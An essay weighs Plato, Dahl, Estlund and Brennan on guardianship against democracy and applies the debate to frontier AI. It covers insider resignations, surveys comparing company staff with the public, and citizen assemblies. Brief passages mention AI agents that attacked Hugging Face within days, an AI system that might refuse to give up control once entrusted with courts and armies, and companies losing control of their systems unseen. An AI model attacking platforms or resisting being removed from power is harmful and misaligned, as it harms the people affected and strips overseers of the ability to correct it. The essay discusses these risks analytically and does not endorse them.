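Plato made the classic case for guardianship in the *Republic*, about 375 BC. In it, Socrates compares a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied navigation. In his ideal city, philosophers rule after an education that lasts until they are fifty. Plato saw that such rulers might still put their own interests first, so he forbade his guardians to own land, houses or gold.

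The American political scientist Robert Dahl applied the question to nuclear weapons. According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote in 1953 that democratic politics did not work effectively on atomic energy policy. He returned to the subject in the book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985) and in a lecture drawn from it, *Las armas nucleares* (1985). The lecture traces the idea of guardianship from Confucius and Plato to Lenin, whose party claimed special knowledge of the laws of history.

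Dahl thought that hardly any policy supported the case for guardians better than nuclear weapons policy. Few public decisions are as complex, and none could harm more people. Defenders of guardianship need only claim that nuclear experts have enough knowledge and enough "virtue", by which Dahl means the will and the ability to pursue the public good. If today's experts fall short, society could find and train better ones. Pointing out that brutal regimes have called themselves guardians is not a sufficient reply, because democratic ideas would also look poor if judged only by their abuses.

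A similar argument applies to AI. Company staff use new models before the public knows they exist, and some decisions cannot wait for an election. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only days to do it.

### What technical knowledge leaves open

Dahl's main reply is that nuclear policy depends on moral choices as well as technical ones. Weapons experts can estimate how many people a strike would kill, but they cannot learn from their training whether a country may threaten a massacre to prevent one, which targets it may hit, or when it should surrender. Dahl imagines a choice between two strategies for which no expert can supply the right answer. One has a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill nearly every American. The other is much less likely to avoid war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population.

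Decisions about AI involve the same kind of choice. Suppose that building a more powerful model brings a benefit *B* if it goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in disaster, and that *p* is the probability of disaster. On average the gamble is worth taking when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Someone who considers the loss four times as large as the benefit would accept a risk of up to 20%, while someone who considers it 99 times as large would accept only 1%. Two experts with these views who both put the risk at 10% would disagree about whether to build the model, and further research on AI would not settle it. They might differ over how much to value future generations, or over whether to judge by the average outcome when the worst one is extinction.

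Experts are also no better than other people at some of the reasoning these choices require. Dahl describes an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky about a flu that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first. When the experimenters describe the same programmes by how many people will die, most choose the second. Sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones.

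Specialists can also be wrong about matters just outside their field. When American planners decided to put several warheads on each missile, critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to single warheads. Similarly, skill at training AI models does not guarantee good judgement about how rival companies or governments will react.

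Dahl doubts that anyone could keep guardians honest. He cites Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, and adds that the people around powerful rulers give them distorted information. No authoritarian regime has found a satisfactory way to select guardians, train them, and remove those who fail. Dahl therefore considers democracy the cautious choice, because a bad dictatorship is far worse than a bad democracy.

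Dahl also argues that people who govern themselves can learn from their mistakes. This argument is weaker for AI, because the first serious mistake could kill everyone. But guardians could not learn from a fatal mistake either, so the risk of irreversible harm is a reason for more caution and more checks, whoever decides.

Shaveko (2024), one of Dahl's critics, argues in *The democracy and substantive justice* that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others, and so questions whether universal suffrage is morally justified. Even if Shaveko is right about the skills, someone still has to identify who has more of them.

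### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund has a different objection to guardianship, which would hold even if the experts were right about everything. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument for *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that political questions have true answers, or that only a few people know them. Estlund instead rejects the premise that those who know the answers should rule.

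Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls inferring a right to rule from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund proposes that a justification for power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Racist views and the wish to dominate others don't qualify, but many mistaken views do. Under this requirement, a state could not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine even if the pope knew God's will.

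Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. If fairness were enough, a country could replace elections with coin tosses, which treat everyone equally because nobody can affect the result. People respect a jury's verdict, even a wrong one, partly because trials tend to get the facts right. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate method available.

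Applied to AI, this means a company cannot justify imposing a risk on the public by showing that its researchers understand the risk best. Cautious experts also could not impose a ban merely because they were right about the danger. Both have to persuade people through a procedure those people have reason to accept. The weak point is deciding which views qualify. It is unclear how much weight to give an objection from someone who dismisses every warning about AI without looking at the evidence.

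The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the well-informed, as less unjust than letting everyone vote, according to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post on his article in *The Philosophical Quarterly*. Brennan replies to Estlund that the fallacy lies in thinking expertise is *sufficient* for power over others. He argues instead from incompetence. Just as a defendant should not have to accept the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence, citizens should not have to accept high-stakes decisions by ignorant or irrational voters. He would therefore take power away from the incompetent without claiming that experts are owed it.

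Brennan's principle is less helpful to AI companies than it may seem. His reforms would restrict who votes, but the remaining voters could still remove the government, whereas the public cannot remove a company's directors. Companies would also have to meet his demand for competence, and a company that decided to build a system much more capable than people without knowing how to control it would fail that test.

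Finding the right experts is also a practical problem. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens in a diverse society may have no good reason to obey experts, or may have reason to follow different ones, so that no expert has authority over everybody. A voter who can't assess a model's safety may also be unable to tell whether the person assessing it is any good.

These arguments don't require ordinary voters to be wise. Bagg, a political scientist writing on the "wisdom of the multitude", accepts that critics have so far been more convincing about voters' competence, but still defends democracy by its results. For example, elections make it harder for a small group to entrench itself in power. This matters especially if one company could pull far ahead of the rest, as Cotra fears.

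### Delegation

A public that rejects guardianship can still leave technical questions to experts through *delegation*, without voting on each one. The public or its representatives set the aims, experts choose the means, and the public can dismiss the experts. Dahl accepts that people may misuse delegated authority. He objects to guardians because the public would give up its authority permanently and could recover it only by revolution.

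Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that we don't have to choose between democracy and epistocracy, because a well-designed representative democracy can put especially competent people in charge. Voters don't need to understand reactor design to choose a government that appoints people who do. Landa and Pevnick also argue that the standard objections to epistocracy don't apply to this form of it.

Formal delegation can fail in practice. Van Buuren observes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that every American president since 1945 has had sole legal authority to start a nuclear war. The president is elected, but nobody can overrule the decision in the minutes it takes. Those given authority may also lack understanding. Dahl quotes the official who, from Johnson's presidency to Carter's, looked after the briefcase containing the president's launch instructions. The official said that no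 president could open the briefcase or received updates on its contents, which changed constantly.

| Decision | Who sets the aims | What the public can see | Who can remove the decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British interest rates | The elected government, through an inflation target | Votes and minutes | The government, by not reappointing them |
| Use of US nuclear weapons | The president | Little, because the plans are secret | Voters, at the next election |
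| Training a frontier AI model | Mostly the company | What the company publishes or the law makes it report | Directors and those who elect them |

Training a frontier model is closer to guardianship than to delegation. The Etzionis' view that builders and users should have final authority wouldn't change that, and neither does Anthropic's Trust, whose trustees the public can't remove. Amodei's plan for a federal agency would move training towards delegation, provided that Congress set the aims and had enough information to judge the results.

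Delegating decisions to experts is especially difficult when a mistake could cause irreversible harm, because dismissing the experts afterward would not undo it. The public's representatives therefore need a say before a dangerous step is taken. For example, they could decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence a company must provide, and experts could then act quickly within those limits.

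### What insiders agree on

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

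This is substantial agreement that the danger is serious, but the estimates behind it are not measurements. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified that people had lost control of AI, the typical answer was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so a disaster from that cause cannot be more likely than one from any cause. The wording or the choice of respondents must explain the difference, much as in the experiment on the flu.

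### What they dispute

Insiders who agree about the danger disagree about what to do. Coxon says Anthropic's staff "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He calls the AI race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, and says a temporary ban on improving models may be necessary. Hubinger answered that Anthropic "is trying its best", but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people). He considers the risk from current models low.

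The reasoning Coxon attributes to Anthropic is an argument for guardianship, and any company could use it. If five companies build dangerous AI because each thinks it is the most responsible, at least four are wrong, and the public has no say in which one it has to trust.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants companies to disclose their progress towards AI that improves itself, report incidents and near-misses, and submit to independent assessments. He also thinks that merely keeping AI progress at today's pace could be a win. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital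 Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to go further. His open letter of October 8, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), rejects the idea that one company or country must win the race because it will behave better than the others. "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable," he writes. Taken literally, this would rule out any project with even a tiny chance of catastrophe, but Hubinger works at a company that carries on despite his estimate of more than 10%. The two could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

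Bengio acknowledges that insiders have a good reason to stay at AI companies, because they have far more information and resources than the public. If everyone worried about safety left, the people still training the models might be the least cautious. But if they all stayed, outside evaluators and regulators would lack people who understand the systems. The better choice probably depends on the job. Someone who can delay a release may do more good by staying, while someone whose warnings are ignored may be more useful at an evaluator or regulator.

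Insiders don't all worry about the same danger, so a government that asked them which risk to deal with first would get several answers. In February, for example, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports her concern that adverts based on users' private conversations could influence people in ways nobody can yet understand or prevent.

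### Whether AI could be the guardian

The dispute then turned to whether people should hand decisions to AI itself. On November 25, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang both argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report, and Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

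A superintelligent ruler would be a new form of Plato's guardian. It might avoid some of Dahl's objections, since it would not be confined to one specialism and would have no need for wealth. But its greater knowledge would not settle moral choices, such as how much risk people ought to accept for a given benefit. Even if the machine were always right, Estlund's question of why people must obey it would remain.

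Amodei's distinction is useful if it depends on whether people can take the decision back. A passenger can stop a self-driving car and go back to driving. A government that let AI run its courts and army might move from delegation to guardianship without deciding to, if after some years nobody else knew how to run them or the system would not give up control.

### Whether the knowledgeable are disinterested

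Plato's guardians could not own property, but many AI company employees own shares whose value depends on the technology's success. Coxon's warning is credible partly because he gave up such shares. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that none of his equity would vest until six. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but was concerned about what growing pressure would lead it to do.

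Bias can come from sources other than money. Bengio writes that for years he fell into "motivated reasoning", minimising colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. His great expertise and apparently good intentions did not prevent this. He now also stands to benefit if talented staff leave the AI companies, although he answers to no shareholders. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI with more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, and his letter invites readers to join efforts like it.

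None of this shows that insiders are dishonest, or that the public should ignore them. Coxon, Hubinger and Bengio have all said things that were embarrassing or against their own interests. But they can be honest witnesses to the danger and still be the wrong people to decide how much of it others must bear, just as a court can hear expert witnesses without letting them choose the verdict.

### How far the public and insiders differ

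Surveys can measure how far experts and the public differ. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* describes a comparison that Anthropic published in October 2026. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from August 11 to 23, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an internal poll from August 9 to 12. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* and IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* give further figures.

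| Belief or forecast | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will carry out research on its own by 2027 | About 90% | 38% |
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers) |
| Median economic growth implied for 2030 | 17.1% | 5.4% |

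The two groups largely agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how fast it will improve, so the public's ignorance of current AI can't explain much of the gap. Staff may have better grounds for their forecasts, since some of them use unreleased models. They may also share an optimism from working together on the same product, and their company's value depends on such expectations. Some of the public's views are changing. In a September survey of 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

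The comparison mainly covers capabilities and the economy, so it doesn't measure whether staff and the public would accept the same risk. Anthropic's employees are also not typical of everyone who understands AI.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers a wider group of specialists. It surveyed 5,410 US adults from August 12 to 18, 2024, and about 1,000 experts, found through AI conferences, between August and October. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 57% of experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and most people in both groups worried more about government regulation being too weak than about it going too far.

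In these results, the public was more pessimistic than the experts, and both wanted stronger rules. That doesn't fit the picture of experts who must protect an unconcerned public. Eileen Yam of Pew told Wiblin in an interview that one of the public's main fears is that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. Voters might well choose more caution than the companies do now.

### Whom people trust to decide

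Anthropic (2026) published a larger survey in June. Between November 1 and December 11, 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

| Institution | Share who trust it to decide |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
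| AI companies | 15% |

Independent experts did best by a wide margin but still fell short of a majority. The result supports giving a large role to independent experts, but not to the companies' own. It also doesn't support guardianship, because the survey didn't ask whether people should be able to remove the experts they trust.

In the same survey, 71% of respondents said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. This can be consistent with only 20% trusting the federal government to decide. Someone can want the government to restrain companies without trusting it to make every decision, and that position is an argument for checks and balances.

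In a poll published by Anthropic, respondents chose up to three ways to make sure AI benefits humanity: 47% picked making companies legally liable for harm, 44% putting safety before growth, and 29% independent watchdogs with real power. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees it, but it published a result that put AI companies last. A separate Annenberg Public Policy Center poll found that majorities across the political spectrum think the government has done too little about AI.

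Opinion surveys can settle whether a claim about public opinion is true. A company that says people want it to lead on safety has to explain why only 15% trust AI companies to decide. Surveys cannot show how dangerous AI is, since a majority can be wrong about a fact. They are also a poor guide to trade-offs unless the questions mention what people would have to give up. It is easy to agree that the government should be involved, but people might be sharply divided over accepting a two-year delay in new medicines to reduce the risk of a disaster.

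A poll cannot grant authority either. Respondents usually answer in a few minutes, without hearing opposing arguments, and nobody has to act on their answers. These surveys also covered only Americans, although the argument for guardianship starts from the claim that the risk falls on everyone.

### Trials of public participation

A citizens' assembly is meant to overcome some of these limits. Organisers choose ordinary people at random and give them time to question experts and discuss the options. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers Ireland as a model. In 2016 Ireland chose 99 citizens to consider, among other questions, its near-total ban on abortion. They recommended changing the constitution, and about two thirds of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The assembly had influence because parliament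 took up its recommendation and the whole electorate made the final decision.

Citizen panels on AI have had less power. In early 2024, 60 randomly chosen people met in Brussels over three weekends at the invitation of Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU Council. They recommended how Europe should approach AI, but EU negotiators had already agreed on the content of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could advise only on later policy.

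In 2023, Anthropic ran a more technical experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, with a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 US adults proposed rules for an AI model and voted on one another's proposals using Polis, software that identifies statements on which different groups agree. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a list of principles, or "constitution", and trained a small model on it.

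The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. It placed more emphasis on balanced, objective answers and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. In tests, the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on language and mathematics. The experiment had a small lasting effect. In 2024 Anthropic credited it when adding a principle about disability to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

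In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave, compared their answers with its own published rules, and changed some of the rules where the two differed.

These trials show that ordinary people can write usable rules for AI, and that companies will adopt some of them. But the companies chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to keep. They asked how a model should talk to its users, not whether to build a more powerful one, how much risk to accept or who should control the off switch. Those decisions depend most on values, and they are the ones that people who argue from expertise would exempt from democracy.

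The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes that an independent institution, not a company or a government, should convene ordinary people to decide only the most basic questions, such as what counts as harm and which limits nobody may override. Its author worked at Arbitrum, a blockchain organisation whose members vote on its rules. Only about 10% of them took part, and the author thinks the rest stayed out because they correctly believed their views would make little difference. An assembly on AI would have the same problem unless someone with power had to respond to its decisions.

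Such an assembly could start by considering how much evidence of safety a company must provide before it trains a much more capable model. Hubinger, Bengio and company executives could testify, and the members could question them about their interests as well as their estimates. A legislature could then adopt the assembly's recommendation or give public reasons for rejecting it.

A national assembly would still leave out most of the people at risk. Attempts at international control have a discouraging history. Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, and the plan collapsed within a year. But organizers can consult people across borders before governments agree on a treaty. In 2021 a Global Assembly on climate change brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world. Governments had no duty to act on its conclusions,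 and an assembly on AI would need at least a few governments to promise a formal reply.
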